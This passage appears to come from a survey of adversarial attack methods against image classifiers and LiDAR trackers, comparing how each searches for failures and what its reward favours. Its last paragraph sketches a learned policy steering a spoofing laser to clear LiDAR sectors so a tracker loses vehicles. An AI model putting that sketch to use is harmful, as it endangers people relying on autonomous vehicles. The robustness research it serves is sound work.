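| PAST | Nothing | Yes, through the tracker | Up to 2,000 runs |
| RLAB and QTRL | A trained policy | Yes | Fewer, after training |
| DBAR, context-free | Nothing | No | Up to 20,000 |
| DBAR, context-aware | A trained policy | No | None |
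| RIBA | Nothing | No | Often 50 to 80, up to 10,000 |

By these criteria, RIBA is less like PAST than its name suggests. PAST and the pixel game both build up a failure over several moves, while RIBA proposes a complete perturbation each time.

The reward also determines which failures a method looks for. PAST searches for likely disturbances, whereas the image attackers search for small ones or stop at the first that works. Sarkar and colleagues describe RLAB's Gaussian noise as similar to real sensor noise, but real noise isn't concentrated in the squares that a classifier relies on most. A method for finding likely failures would have to include the probability of that placement in its reward.

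Neither tree search nor a trained policy can guarantee safety in practice. A tree search can in principle try every sequence of moves in a finite game, and the 2017 attempt at a safety proof relied on this, but real searches stop long before then. A trained policy has no such guarantee even in theory, because it can settle on one kind of attack and never try others.

None of these attackers is a trained policy that perturbs LiDAR points, and it is unclear whether anyone has built one. *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists signals and "3D images" among the possible uses of an extended RLAB, but this doesn't establish that RLAB works on LiDAR scans. The number of values to choose would be a serious obstacle. Shifting every point in a KITTI scan means setting about 300,000 coordinates, 14 times as many values as OPTIMAL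 had to set.

A policy that controls a spoofing laser would have a much easier task. For each scan, it could choose just the direction and width of the sector to clear. If its reward rose with the tracker's error, the policy would receive the information about near misses that PAST lacks, and it could learn how long a gap must last before the tracker loses a vehicle.
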